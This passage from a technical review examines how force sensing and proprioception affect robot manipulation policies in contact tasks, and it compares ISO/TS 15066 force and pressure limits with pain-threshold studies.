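A wrong torque constant K also distorts motor-based estimates. With a hand-built model of the arm, τ_free doesn't depend on K, so a wrong K can produce a false force even when nothing touches the arm. In *FACTR 2*, the network learns τ_free from torques calculated with the same K, so a wrong K changes every estimate by the same percentage. *FACTR 2* notes that this error matters less for a policy because training rescales the policy's inputs, but it does matter for a limit in newtons, including one that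 triggers a stop after a collision. If K is 20% too low, a 50-newton limit based on these estimates allows an actual force of 62.5 newtons.

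## What policies trained without force do in contact, and what adding force changes

In contact tasks, a policy without force input tends to press a part against the wrong spot, or to reach the right spot and then stop too early or too late. Parés-Morlans and colleagues at Stanford University studied both kinds of failure in almost 2,500 trials on a real robot arm. Adding a force input improved the results, but a change in training that needed no sensor improved them more. Two earlier designs that used force did barely better than the policy without it.

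### Pressing on the rim and pushing past the stop

The five tasks were inserting a power plug, a USB connector and a key, pressing a button until it locks, and erasing a mark from a whiteboard. For each task, people recorded 100 demonstrations with a remote control that let them feel the contact force. Every policy started from the same pretrained VLA, π0.5, and was fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. Each policy then had 40 attempts per task, of up to 60 seconds each.

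Two of the tasks are designed with a hidden variable. The keys look identical but differ in length, so the images don't show how far to insert each one. The button locks only above a certain force, and the researchers collected the demonstrations so that pressing as hard as possible would not work.

In one failed plug insertion, the plug landed slightly off the holes, and the measured force climbed and then levelled off as the arm kept pressing the plug against the socket's rim. This levelling off would be expected from the robot's controller, which applies each command relative to the arm's current pose and so limits how hard the arm pushes. Parés-Morlans and colleagues call the failed insertion a precision failure, because the policy needed to move the plug by less than a millimetre and didn't.

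In a force failure, the policy doesn't respond to what the contact force indicates. In one trial, the plug entered the holes but the policy stopped before the plug was fully seated, so the final rise in force never came. With the key, the policy made the opposite error and kept pushing past the seating point after the key reached its hard stop. This failure is most like the trapped finger, because in both cases the arm keeps pushing after something has stopped moving and the resistance has risen.

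The table gives the success rates. FACT, the team's own method, combines a new noise schedule with a force input. The last two rows are earlier designs that the team rebuilt on π0.5. *ForceVLA* (2025) turns the current force reading into a token and merges it with the image and instruction tokens in a "mixture of experts", a set of small networks with a router that chooses among them. The rebuilt version of *TA-VLA* (2025) compresses about two seconds of force readings into one token for the part of the network that generates actions.

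| Policy | Force input | Plug | USB | Button | Key | Whiteboard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | no | 30% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 15% | 100% | 39% |
| π0.5 with new noise schedule | no | 50% | 47.5% | 57.5% | 37.5% | 87.5% | 56% |
| FACT | yes | 57.5% | 47.5% | 75% | 60% | 90% | 66% |
| ForceVLA | yes | 32.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 42.5% | 77.5% | 40.5% |
| TA-VLA | yes | 30% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 97.5% | 37.5% |

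### A large gain without a sensor

The new noise schedule changes how π0.5 learns small movements. Flow matching trains the network on blends of demonstrated actions and random noise. Each training example gets a random share of noise, n, drawn from a distribution called the noise schedule. When n is close to 1, the demonstrated movement is barely visible and the network can learn only roughly where the arm should go. When n is close to 0, the network has to learn the last fine adjustments.

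The usual schedule for π0.5 favours high noise. It is a Beta(1.5, 1) distribution, for which the chance that n is below 0.2 is 0.2^1.5, or about 9%. This suits large movements better than contact, where the demonstrated movements shrink almost to nothing. Parés-Morlans and colleagues replaced it with a logit-normal schedule:

n = 1 / (1 + e^−(z − 1.5))

where z comes from a standard normal distribution. Now n is below 0.2 whenever z is below about 0.11, which happens about 55% of the time, or six times as often as before. The network, the demonstrations and the sensors stay the same.

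This change alone raised the average success rate from 39% to 56%, which is 17 of the 27 percentage points between the original policy and FACT. A check on 20 held-out plug demonstrations supports the researchers' explanation. The new schedule reduced the policy's error in reproducing movements by 5 to 13% for movements under 5 millimetres, but by only 2 to 7% for those of 12 to 20 millimetres.

The strongest statistical evidence of improvement is on the button task, which the team had classed as dependent on force. Success there rose from 5 to 23 of 40 trials without any force input. Success also rose from 12 to 20 of 40 on plug insertion and from 15 to 19 on USB insertion, but neither gain is significant at the usual 5% level. An older model, π0, reached 47.5% on the button and 45% on the key with neither force input nor the new schedule. So when a policy without force input fails at a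 contact task, the failure is weak evidence that the missing force signal caused it. The policy may have been poor at small movements, which more practice can fix. Finer movements would not help with the trapped finger, because the policy's inputs don't show it.

### Making force useful to the policy

FACT keeps the new schedule and adds the force signal in three ways:

1. **Current contact.** The wrist sensor takes 400 readings a second, or about 27 per policy step. The software averages them into six numbers, and a small network turns these into a correction, Δγ. Each layer of the action-generating network normally multiplies its internal signals by a scale factor γ. FACT uses γ + Δγ instead, so contact changes how strongly the whole network responds to its other inputs.
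2. **Recent history.** An encoder turns each of the previous 30 steps, covering two seconds, into a token. The same force can mean different things depending on whether it is rising or falling.
3. **A contact gate.** During training, the parts that process force don't learn from moments when the force is below 0.5 newtons. Most of a demonstration takes place in free space, and without the gate these parts would mostly fit sensor noise.

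Adding force input to the new schedule raised success from 37.5% to 60% on the key task and from 57.5% to 75% on the button task. It made no difference on USB insertion and little on the plug. The published significance tests compare FACT with the original π0.5, so they measure the combined effect of force and the schedule. Comparing FACT with the schedule-only policy in the same way gives p-values of about 0.04 for the key and 0.08 for the button. Force probably helped on both tasks, but the evidence is much weaker than the published p-values of less than 0.001 suggest. Results from a second model, GR00T N1, provide some further support. Its success rate on the key task was 15% originally, 12.5% with the new schedule and 35% with the full method.

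Success depended heavily on how much recent force or touch data the policy received. Without the force history, FACT's success fell to 20% on the key and 12.5% on the button, well below the schedule-only policy, which had no force input. In Huang and colleagues' tests with touch sensors, success at slicing jelly similarly fell from 53% to 27% when the policy received one touch frame instead of five. They explain that a steady grip and one about to slip often look identical in a single frame.

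### Force sensors that policies don't use

A policy can receive force readings and still make little use of them. To test for this, Parés-Morlans and colleagues retrained and ran three force-equipped policies with random numbers in place of the force readings. If real readings had been helping, success should fall.

| Policy | Plug, real force → noise | Key, real force → noise | Button, real force → noise |
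|---|---|---|---|
| FACT | 57.5% → 40% | 60% → 5% | 75% → 17.5% |
| ForceVLA | 32.5% → 40% | 42.5% → 15% | 12.5% → 17.5% |
| TA-VLA | 30% → 22.5% | 15% → 25% | 20% → 12.5% |

FACT collapsed on the key and the button. ForceVLA's success fell significantly only on the key. TA-VLA's did not change significantly on any task, so its force sensor apparently contributed little or nothing. The size of FACT's collapse overstates the value of real force, because FACT with noise did far worse than the schedule-only policy, which means the noise itself hurt performance.

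Another comparison, in which all three policies used the new noise schedule, supports the same conclusion. ForceVLA succeeded in 30% of trials on both the key and button tasks, and TA-VLA succeeded in 32.5% on the key and 42.5% on the button. The policy without force input succeeded in 37.5% and 57.5%. Both force-equipped policies therefore did worse on the two tasks designed to need force, though with 40 trials each, some of the gaps could be chance.

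A network may neglect a force sensor for several reasons. The pretrained model has learned from huge numbers of images and no force readings. Xie and Correll describe a project that added touch to such a model and found that ordinary fine-tuning left it relying too much on cameras and robot positions. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAVLA* that images also produce many more tokens than force readings. And behaviour cloning only rewards a match with the demonstrated action, which the images usually predict well enough. If the drawer runs freely in 99 of 100 demonstrations, learning to read the force sensor improves the match in only one. *FR-VLA* (2026) says the usual designs provide "force exposure rather than force grounding", since nothing in their training specifies when force should affect the action.

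A wrist sensor, or even a force input in the policy, therefore doesn't show a buyer that a robot will ease off when it meets resistance. Someone has to check whether the policy's actions change when the force changes.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ForceDelta-VLA*, tested how a policy trained with force performs when its force readings are replaced with zeros. In this policy, a slow network proposes movements without force readings, and a small, fast network corrects them using force readings from the last tenth of a second. When the trained correction network received zeros, success fell from 85% to 65% on two one-armed tasks and from 75% to 55% on two two-armed tasks. The average peak force in successful trials rose from 11.7 to 15.9 newtons on the one-armed tasks and from 12.8 to 17.7 newtons on the two-armed tasks. Switching off the force correction had about the same effect, so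 on these tasks the policy with zeroed readings performed roughly as if it had no force input. A sensor that failed and output zeros would create a similar situation.

### Other ways to add force and touch

Results for the same design vary widely between studies. *ForceVLA* reports that its force module improved average success by 23.2% over policies based on π0. Li and colleagues found that ForceVLA beat π0 by about 26 percentage points, but its lead over the newer π0.5 was only 7 points in tests by Dong and colleagues and 1.5 points in tests at Stanford. Part of the difference may come from the starting model. With π0 as the starting model, the Stanford team found that ForceVLA raised success on the plug task from 32.5% to 55%, but they found no gain on the key or button tasks.

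Developers also disagree about where in the network the contact signal should go. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that *TA-VLA* found torque readings more helpful in the part that generates actions than in the part that interprets the scene, and that summarising the torque history in one token works best. Li and colleagues also feed force to the action-generating part, and they let it revise a chunk of actions several times during execution. The revisions are more frequent when the model predicts an imminent change in force. This reduces the delay that chunking creates.

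Three other projects used touch sensors on the fingers. Huang and colleagues trained a touch encoder on their matched recordings of touch and force, so that touch sequences produced by similar forces get similar codes. They then connected the encoder to π0.5 and called the result TaF-VLA. In another version, they trained a network to predict the force in newtons and gave the policy that number. The two versions did about equally well with familiar sensors, but with an unfamiliar one, the version using codes averaged about 60% success and the version using predicted forces 30%.

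In *TacVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attached an array of 120 pressure sensors to one finger and let the policy use the touch signal only during contact. The clearest gain came when the robot had to find and pick up an object inside a dark box. The force-blind π0.5 often lifted its gripper without grasping anything and succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, compared with 14 for TacVLA. With the touch signal always on, TacVLA succeeded in 8 of 20. The paper also reports that always-on touch did worse than no touch on one disassembly task, but the difference was a single trial (12 successes compared with 13).

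*VLA-Touch* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) leaves the VLA unchanged and adds a second, smaller network that adjusts its actions using touch and camera images. It also adds a language model, GPT-4o, that plans the task from written descriptions of what the finger sensor has touched. The planner's results show again that a model can receive a signal without being able to use it. When GPT-4o received raw touch images, it judged whether a cup was full correctly only half the time, which is no better than guessing, but it was right 90% of the time when the force was written out in words and numbers.

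The table compares these designs with force-blind or touch-blind policies. The tasks differ, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Contact signal | Trials per task | Without the signal | With the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parés-Morlans and colleagues (FACT) | wrist force | 40 | 56% (new schedule) | 66% |
| Li and colleagues (FAVLA) | wrist force | 20–30 | 43% | 89% |
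| Dong and colleagues (ForceDelta-VLA) | force estimated from joint torques | 20 | 47% | 82% |
| Huang and colleagues (TaF-VLA) | touch images | 15 | 37% | 65% |
| Zhang and colleagues (TacVLA), disassembly | pressure array | 20 | 64% | 84% |
| Bi and colleagues (VLA-Touch), actions only | touch images | 20 | 30% | 53% |

Most of these gains mix the effect of the sensor with that of a new network or training method. In the Stanford work, comparing FACT with the original π0.5 would have made a 10-point gain look like 27 points. Bi and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping the second network but removing its touch input. The system then succeeded in 17 of 60 trials, compared with 32 with touch and 18 for the VLA alone, so the improvement in that project did depend on touch.

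### Which tasks need force?

π0.5, which has no force input, erased the whiteboard in all 40 trials. Parés-Morlans and colleagues explain that the arm's compliant, spring-like controller kept the eraser pressed to the board, so the policy only had to move it sideways. The policies with force inputs did no better, and ForceVLA failed nine times. If π0.5 and ForceVLA were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 400 experiments, so adding the force module probably did some harm.

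Policies without force input had more trouble erasing whiteboards in other studies. In Huang and colleagues' tests, π0.5 erased the board in 33% of trials and TaF-VLA in 60%. Dong and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded in 70% of trials with one arm and 50% with two, compared with 90% and 85% for their own method. The robots, demonstrations and criteria for success differed, so no single cause clearly explains the results. But a task's name is clearly not enough to tell whether it needs a force input, and a good controller can partly substitute for one.

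Xie and Correll doubt that learned policies are good enough yet for force to matter much, though they name pouring, inserting pegs and handling delicate objects among the few tasks that call for it. They point out that people with numbed fingers can eventually complete tasks by sight. Soft robot hands have also turned objects between their fingers without any sensing, relying on the fingers' shape and flexibility. Better network designs have greatly improved performance on tasks such as folding cloth without adding sensors.

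Some of the newer results fit this view. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the force-blind π0.5 inserted tubes in 8 of 15 trials and TaF-VLA in 10. The gap was small because the main difficulty was lining up the tube. Doubling the number of demonstrations from 100 to 200 raised π0.5's success at picking up food with tongs from 13% to 40%, although TaF-VLA did at least as well with only 100. But π0.5 never picked up a weight with tweezers, while TaF-VLA did in a third of its trials. π0.5 didn't grip hard enough, and the cameras couldn't detect the first tiny slips.

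Xie and Correll also give arguments against their own position. They think evidence from humans shows that the senses overlap, and they reject the conclusion that vision alone is enough for reliable, high performance. In the projects they reviewed, adding force consistently made robots faster and more robust. In one project, policies without a force input succeeded less often, took longer and pressed harder than policies with one on the same tasks.

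Whether a task needs force sensing is too narrow a question for safety. A policy without it can score well at closing drawers and still keep pushing in the rare case where a finger is trapped. Developers may leave out force sensors for the very tasks where researchers find them unnecessary, and some of those robots will work near people.

### How hard the robots pressed

Few studies report how hard a robot pressed. The main results for FACT, TaF-VLA, TacVLA and VLA-Touch are all success rates. Xie and Correll put 8 of the 64 experiments in their survey above 10 newtons, relying mostly on their own estimates.

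Li et al. and Dong et al. are exceptions. Both recorded the highest contact force in each trial and averaged these peaks across trials, as the table shows. Li et al. used π0 as the force-blind policy, and Dong et al. used π0.5.

| Policy | Gear assembly, Li and colleagues | Box flipping, Li and colleagues | One-armed tasks, Dong and colleagues | Two-armed tasks, Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
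| Force-blind | 12.5 N | 12.8 N | 18.9 N | 20.4 N |
| TA-VLA | 13.5 N | 11.0 N | 16.5 N | 15.9 N |
| ForceVLA | 10.9 N | 12.6 N | 16.0 N | 16.8 N |
| FAVLA | 7.6 N | 10.9 N | not tested | not tested |
| ForceDelta-VLA | not tested | not tested | 11.8 N | 12.5 N |

The newest designs reduced average peak force by 15 to 39% compared with the policies without force input. The older designs with force input had mixed results. On gear assembly, TA-VLA pressed one newton harder than the policy without force input, though that difference may be due to chance.

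Policies that succeeded more often did not always make gentler contact, so measuring success alone can miss an increase in force. Li and colleagues built up their method one part at a time, starting with a module that predicts future force. This module raised success on gear assembly from 63% to 70%, but it also raised the average peak force from 12.5 to 13.6 newtons. The force fell to 7.6 newtons only after they added the quick revisions during a chunk and a mechanism that adjusts how much weight force gets.

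Dong and colleagues' averages probably understate the problem because they include only successful trials. The force-blind policy failed in more than half of its trials, and jammed connectors, which can produce high forces, count as failures. Dong and colleagues also estimated force from joint torques, so comparisons between policies on the same robot are more reliable than the absolute numbers. Li and colleagues averaged over all trials and measured force with a wrist sensor.

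Policies with a force input can still apply much more force to unfamiliar objects. When the gear was smaller than in training, TA-VLA's average peak force rose from 13.5 to 20.6 newtons and FAVLA's rose from 7.6 to 13.6. Dong and colleagues tested another policy with a force input, ImplicitRDP, on new objects. It succeeded in five of 30 trials, and its peak force in those five averaged 45.9 newtons, about three times its level on familiar objects.

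Delay can also increase contact force. When Dong and colleagues added 200 milliseconds of delay to the slow part of their system, the average peak force in two insertion tasks rose by 3.7 newtons. In a version that used force but had no fast corrections, it rose by 9.6 newtons.

*Opt2VLA* (2026) studies humanoid robots whose policy outputs a target force along with the movement. The paper compares this target with the force the robot actually applies and reports that the two were consistent across its tasks. This comparison is more useful for safety than a success rate, but it covers only contact that the policy intended.

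Even the best of these policies sometimes kept pushing when it should have backed off. In ForceDelta-VLA's failed insertions, the connector often hit the rim or went in at a slight angle and jammed. The slow network then often kept moving the connector forward, and the force-based correction was too small to pull it back.

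## What leaving out joint and pose signals changes

Some developers remove proprioception too, so the policy receives only camera images and an instruction. This often helps a robot handle objects in new places, because a policy that receives its arm's position can learn to repeat recorded movements and make little use of the images. But proprioception can show that something is blocking the arm, and on a robot without a force sensor it is the most readily available sign of unexpected contact.

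### The gap between commanded and achieved position

Under impedance control, an arm that meets resistance stops short of its commanded position, and the gap grows with the force. In the drawer example, suppose the stiffness is 1,000 N/m and each command sets a target one centimetre from the arm's measured position. If the drawer runs freely with 3 newtons of friction, the arm is still about 3 millimetres short when the next command arrives, but if a finger blocks the drawer, the arm is short by all 10 millimetres.

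Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this signal in *Mind the Gap* by pressing a low-cost arm against a digital scale. When the arm pressed slowly on something rigid, the gap accounted for more than 95% of the variation in force. But the arm's stiffness differed between a contracted and an extended pose by 60% sideways and 81% vertically, so the same gap could correspond to 10 newtons in one pose and 18 in another. A gap also appears without any obstacle when the arm moves fast or carries a load.

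The gap between commanded and achieved positions can still be very useful to a policy. Xu and colleagues trained two versions of the VLA π0 to output the operator's commands. One received the arm's achieved positions, and the other also received the commands. Adding the commands raised success at wiping a surface from 4 to 18 of 20 trials, and at inserting a plug into hidden holes from 8 to 16. When the holes were visible to the wrist camera, each version succeeded in 19 trials, so the extra signal helped where the images were ambiguous.

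Most VLAs don't receive this gap. As *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* points out, they usually take only the current pose, which is the same for a free and a blocked drawer. Leaving out the pose therefore removes less contact information than it might seem. In *FILIC* (2025), a policy given images and the achieved gripper position succeeded in 68% of simulated trials, compared with 90% when it also received an estimate of the contact force.

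A short history of poses can show that the arm has stalled. *Blind Dexterity* (2026) reports that humanoid robots without cameras gathered information about an object from their joint readings after touching it. In the study of proprioceptive state, eight recent poses raised success on multi-step kitchen tasks from 28% to 39%, while eight copies of the current pose raised it only to 31%. But longer histories can also lower success. When Xu and colleagues gave their policy nine time steps of positions and commands instead of one, success with the hidden plug holes fell from 16 to 12 of 20. They attribute the drop to the policy following past movements instead of the current contact.

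A single reading of the gripper's opening is more informative than a single reading of the arm's pose. *ACiT* (2026) describes a failed grasp in which the gripper closes completely without grasping the cube, while the camera still shows the cube nearby. A policy without proprioception has to detect the empty gripper from the images.

### Better results in new places

*Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for removing proprioception. For each of three pick-and-place tasks, the researchers recorded 300 demonstrations at a table height of 80 centimetres, then tested the robots at 72 and 90 centimetres. Policies with proprioception never succeeded at the new heights, while policies without it, which the researchers call State-free Policies, succeeded in 85% of trials on average. When the researchers moved objects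 or robot arms horizontally, removing proprioception raised average success from 6% to 64%. In the original set-up, both kinds of policy did about equally well.

A check by Zhao and colleagues showed that the height reading caused much of the problem. With proprioception, the robot failed all 60 attempts to put a pen in a holder at the new table heights. When they shifted the reported height by the same amount as the table, it succeeded in all 60. The policy had learned to associate particular movements with particular arm positions, and this association stopped working when the table height changed.

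State-free Policies need two conditions to work well:

1. **Relative gripper movements.** The policy outputs a movement from the gripper's current pose, such as two centimetres down. If the table and gripper are both higher, the wrist camera's view is the same and so is the right movement. An absolute target would send the gripper to the old height. Relative joint movements don't work either, because the same change in joint angles moves the gripper differently when the arm is in another posture.
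2. **A full view of the task.** The main experiments used two wide-angle cameras on the wrist, above and below the gripper. In the pen task, success at new heights was 98% with these cameras and an overhead camera, but 22% with the overhead camera alone. Simpler scenes sometimes needed only one ordinary wrist camera.

With the other action formats, State-free Policies succeeded every time in the original set-up but never at the new heights or positions.

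The first condition also affects contact force. If each relative command is added to the previous target, a blocked arm pushes harder with each command. A developer who adopts a State-free Policy therefore needs to check which position each command is added to.

Zhao and colleagues report success rates but no contact forces, and their tasks mostly involve picking up, placing or folding things. They also report that, on two-armed robots, an unfamiliar camera view of the idle arm occasionally made that arm move unexpectedly. Such a movement could be dangerous to someone standing beside the arm.

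### How the pose signal displaces the images

During training, a network can often reduce its error faster by using the pose than by using images, because a pose is a few precise numbers, while an image contains thousands of pixels that may barely change as the gripper closes. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, found that relying on the pose left the network worse at using images when the robot had to locate an object and change its movement.

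Researchers ran a vision-only policy on a simulated assembly task and, for ten time steps, replaced its actions with those of a policy that also received proprioception. The replacement made little difference while the arm kept moving in one direction, but it noticeably reduced success when the arm had to locate the base or fit the parts together.

Lu and colleagues then kept the pose signal but slowed the network's learning from it at those moments. They updated the weights ω that process proprioception by

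ω_new = ω − λ(1 − ρ)η∇L

where η is the learning rate, ∇L is the gradient of the training error, λ is a constant set to 0.3, and ρ is the estimated probability that the robot is changing from one movement to another. When ρ is close to 1, these weights hardly change, so the network has to reduce its error by using the images. The method applies this rule only in the first half of training.

Across eight simulated tasks, average success was 73% with vision alone, 63% with ordinary use of proprioception and 81% with the new rule. On six real-robot tasks, the same three methods succeeded 76, 52 and 99 times out of 120. The researchers also froze the image-processing part of each network and trained a new output stage on its features alone. Success at assembly with objects in unfamiliar positions was 45% after ordinary training and 69% after training with the new rule. This supports the explanation,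 since the images had become more useful to the network.

A robot's starting pose can determine which hand it uses. Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, had a simulated humanoid pick up an apple and put it on a plate. They tested policies based on the VLA GR00T 20 times from each of 17 starting poses. With one policy and starting pose, the robot used its right hand in 7 of 8 recorded attempts even though the apple was on the left.

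Changing two joint angles in the right arm to match another pose reduced right-hand use to 0 of 4. The reverse swap raised it from 0 of 12 to 7 of 7. Changing two other joints had no such effect. These samples are small, but the effect was large in both directions.

Moving the joints also changed what the cameras saw, so the proprioceptive input wasn't the only cause. Blacking out the right wrist camera reduced wrong-hand attempts from 97% to 41%. A vision-only policy could therefore learn a similar shortcut from images of its own arm.

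More varied demonstrations raised the success rate. In an earlier dataset, the starting pose depended on which side the apple was on. Jung and Park replaced it with a similar amount of data from eight starting poses, each paired with apples on both sides. Average success across six test poses rose from 6% to 63% without wrist cameras and from 14% to 73% with them.

Over-reliance on proprioception can also make a robot continue after a visible failure. In *ReViP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) closed a gripper too early, beside a cup, so that the gripper reading suggested a successful grasp while the images showed the cup still on the table. The policy continued to the destination in 46 of 50 trials. Setting its proprioceptive input to zero reduced this to 17 trials, but also lowered its success rate in normal use from 70% to 40%.

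### Is removing the signal the best fix?

Several studies found a better option than either using joint and pose signals as usual or removing them completely. In *When Absolute State Fails*, Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) tested a robot that moves along two rails to stand bottles upright on shop shelves. With absolute rail positions, the robot moved so dangerously at unfamiliar shelves that the researchers stopped the test. Leaving out the rail positions worked better, but measuring them from the robot's starting point in each attempt worked best. In *SLA* (2026), the best policy was trained with proprioception hidden in a random 25% of examples.

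The table gives success rates in percent. The tests differ, so comparisons are meaningful only within a row.

| Study and test | Signal included | Signal removed | Signal kept in a modified way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, new table heights | 0 | 85 | not included in this average |
| Lu and colleagues, simulated tasks | 63 | 73 | 81 (slower learning from it) |
| Alvarez and colleagues, shop shelves | 2.5 | 20 | 37.5 (relative to starting point) |
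| *SLA*, simulated two-armed tasks | 38 | 57 | 79 (hidden in 25% of examples) |
| *Let It Be Simple* (2026), LIBERO simulations | 94.5 | 24.5 | not tested |
| Zhao and colleagues, LIBERO simulations | 94 | 94.5 | not tested |

The two LIBERO results conflict, even though they come from the same set of simulated tasks. In *Let It Be Simple*, the policy without proprioception reproduced recorded movements as accurately as the full policy, but failed when its own actions determined what happened next. When the researchers restarted failed attempts from just before the grasp, the full policy completed 94% of them. State-free Policies did well on LIBERO, so removing proprioception doesn't always cause this failure, but low error on recordings doesn't show that removing it is safe.

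### Contact after the signal is gone

*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these studies to a test of contact safety. The researchers trained π0.5 and GR00T with and without proprioception and recorded contact forces, unintended contact and dropped objects in simulation. With normal camera images, removing proprioception made little difference. Forces above 100 newtons that lasted at least five time steps (a quarter of a second) occurred in at most one of 150 attempts for every policy.

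When the wrist camera failed, removing proprioception did not always change the results in the same direction. When the image went black after the gripper had closed, removing proprioception raised the share of attempts with a dropped object from 4% to 29% for π0.5 and from 7% to 43% for GR00T. When the image froze at the start, sustained high forces occurred in 36% of π0.5's attempts with proprioception and 30% without it, compared with 28% and 33% for GR00T. Suh and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

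This study doesn't answer the drawer question, because the researchers didn't put an unexpected obstacle in the robot's path and wouldn't have counted a 50-newton push on a finger as a high force. Their proprioceptive input was also a single reading of the gripper's pose and finger positions, without the commanded position. None of the other studies above tested whether removing proprioception makes a robot press harder on something that blocks it.

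The rubber-block test suggested earlier could fill this gap if a separate sensor measured the force and the test compared policies given images alone, the current pose, a few recent poses, or both commanded and achieved positions. Comparing only the first two could make proprioception look useless for safety, because a policy given only the current pose may do no better than one given images alone.

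### Keeping the signal outside the policy

A developer can remove proprioception from the policy and still use it for safety, because the robot's controller needs it anyway. The controller in *IMPACT* (2026), for example, uses the gap between the desired and actual gripper pose. A separate monitor could read this gap and stop the arm when the gap gets too large. The policy would never receive the signal, so couldn't learn to use it as a shortcut.

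In the drawer example, a limit of 6 millimetres would distinguish the free drawer's 3-millimetre gap from the blocked drawer's 10-millimetre gap. The monitor would have to check just before each new command, because every command opens a one-centimetre gap even when nothing is in the way. The limit would also have to allow for posture, speed and load. At the same stiffness, holding a 500-gram object, which weighs about 5 newtons, would open a vertical gap of 5 millimetres. *Physical AI* warns that errors in the robot's model can cause false alarms when the robot uses proprioception to detect contact.

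None of these studies tested a State-free Policy with such a monitor, but the combination looks promising because each part uses the signal it handles best. The monitor would also have to control what happens after a stop. If the finger is still hidden and the images haven't changed, a vision-only policy will probably push again as soon as the robot restarts.

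## How contact force injures people and what limits the standards set

A robot can injure someone by striking them or by trapping part of their body against something. Force data could help a policy mainly with trapping, because the contact lasts long enough for the policy to respond. Safety standards set separate limits for the two cases, but the limits can be hard to apply, as with the finger trapped in the drawer.

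### Trapping and impact

In quasi-static contact, the robot traps a body part, so the force lasts for as long as the robot pushes. In transient contact, the robot hits a body part that is free to recoil, such as a passer-by's arm, and the force lasts only a fraction of a second.

Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Robot Reflexes*, divide a collision into an initial impact and a slower push that may follow. The force of the impact depends on the speed and mass of the robot and the person, and it rises and falls too quickly for the robot's controller to reduce it. A developer can limit it only in advance, for example with a slower movement, a lighter arm or a soft covering. The controller does have time to act during the push. Vorndamme and colleagues write that this push causes most real injuries and especially deaths. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with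 collaborative robots* likewise describes clamping and squeezing as the most common injuries from industrial robots.

Even a policy with perfect force readings therefore couldn't soften the first blow. It could only ease off afterwards.

Some contacts fit both categories. ISO/TS 15066, the specification that introduced the limits, describes quasi-static contact as trapping and transient contact as brief. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on how engineers interpret the specification, points out that a robot might trap a hand, detect the collision and retreat at once. That contact meets both descriptions because the hand is trapped, but only briefly. The classification matters because the limit for transient contact is generally about twice the limit for quasi-static contact.

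### Force and pressure

Pressure is force divided by the area over which it acts. A push of 100 newtons through a padded surface of 10 square centimetres gives an average pressure of 10 N/cm². The same push through a metal corner of 1 square centimetre gives 100 N/cm².

A robot near people has to stay below both a force limit and a pressure limit. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the pressure limit matters most for edges on tools and workpieces, and the force limit for broad contact, such as with a padded arm. A wrist sensor measures force but not the contact area, so it can't show whether the pressure is below the limit.

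### The pain tests behind the limits

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066 in 2016 for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. One arrangement it covers is power and force limiting, which allows a moving robot to touch someone as long as force and pressure stay below the limits for the part of the body it touches. According to *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023), these limits come from pain thresholds.

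Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace part of the evidence to a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until they began to feel pain. The researchers used a small metal block with rounded edges, so the results apply when a fairly narrow object traps part of the body.

The force limits for blunt contact have a weaker basis. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) describe these limits as preliminary estimates from published literature. To replace them, the team tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body. In the trapping tests, an experimenter turned a crank that slowly pressed a block or a foam pad against the skin. At the first slight pain, the volunteer pressed a switch that immediately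 released the force. In the impact tests, a pendulum struck the same place a little faster each time until the volunteer said it hurt.

The table compares the ISO/TS 15066 force limits for trapping, as given in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023), with the limits that Behrens and colleagues proposed for blunt contact. Each range covers several tested places in the same body region. The stiffness and effective mass values are those ISO/TS 15066 gives for calculating impacts.

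| Body region | ISO limit, trapping | Proposed limit, trapping | Proposed limit, impact | Stiffness | Effective mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 60–110 N | 90–150 N | 150 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
| Face | 65 N | 40 N | 70 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
| Chest | 140 N | 60–80 N | 110 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 120–160 N | 250–390 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg |

The experiments support the ISO limit for hands but suggest that the chest limit is about twice as high as it should be. The lowest proposed value for the head, 60 newtons at the temple, is also less than half the ISO limit.

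Behrens and colleagues set their limits at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, as ISO/TS 15066 does for trapping by narrow objects. At that level, about three quarters of people like the volunteers would feel slight pain.

For a brief impact, ISO/TS 15066 generally doubles the trapping limit, which gives 280 newtons for a hand. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* also reports that people typically tolerate about twice as much force in an impact before feeling pain. In the tests by Behrens and colleagues, the ratio for blunt contact averaged 1.8 but ranged from 1.1 to 2.7. Doubling is therefore close to the average, but it allows too much force on some parts of the body.

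The original Mainz pressure measurements may be too high. Behrens and colleagues repeated the procedure with 11 people, and the Mainz values were on average almost three times as high as theirs. The difference was largest at the abdomen, where the Mainz value was 335 N/cm² and the new value was 49 N/cm². The new sample was small, but its values were much closer to those from a separate study of 90 men. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* also found that pain began below the ISO limits.

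### From a force limit to a speed limit

Because a controller can't reduce the initial impact, engineers need to know how fast the robot may move beforehand. ISO/TS 15066 uses a simple model with two masses, the robot and the body part, and a spring between them that represents soft tissue. Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit as follows:

1. A robot with effective mass m_robot moves at speed v towards a body part with effective mass m_human, which is at rest.
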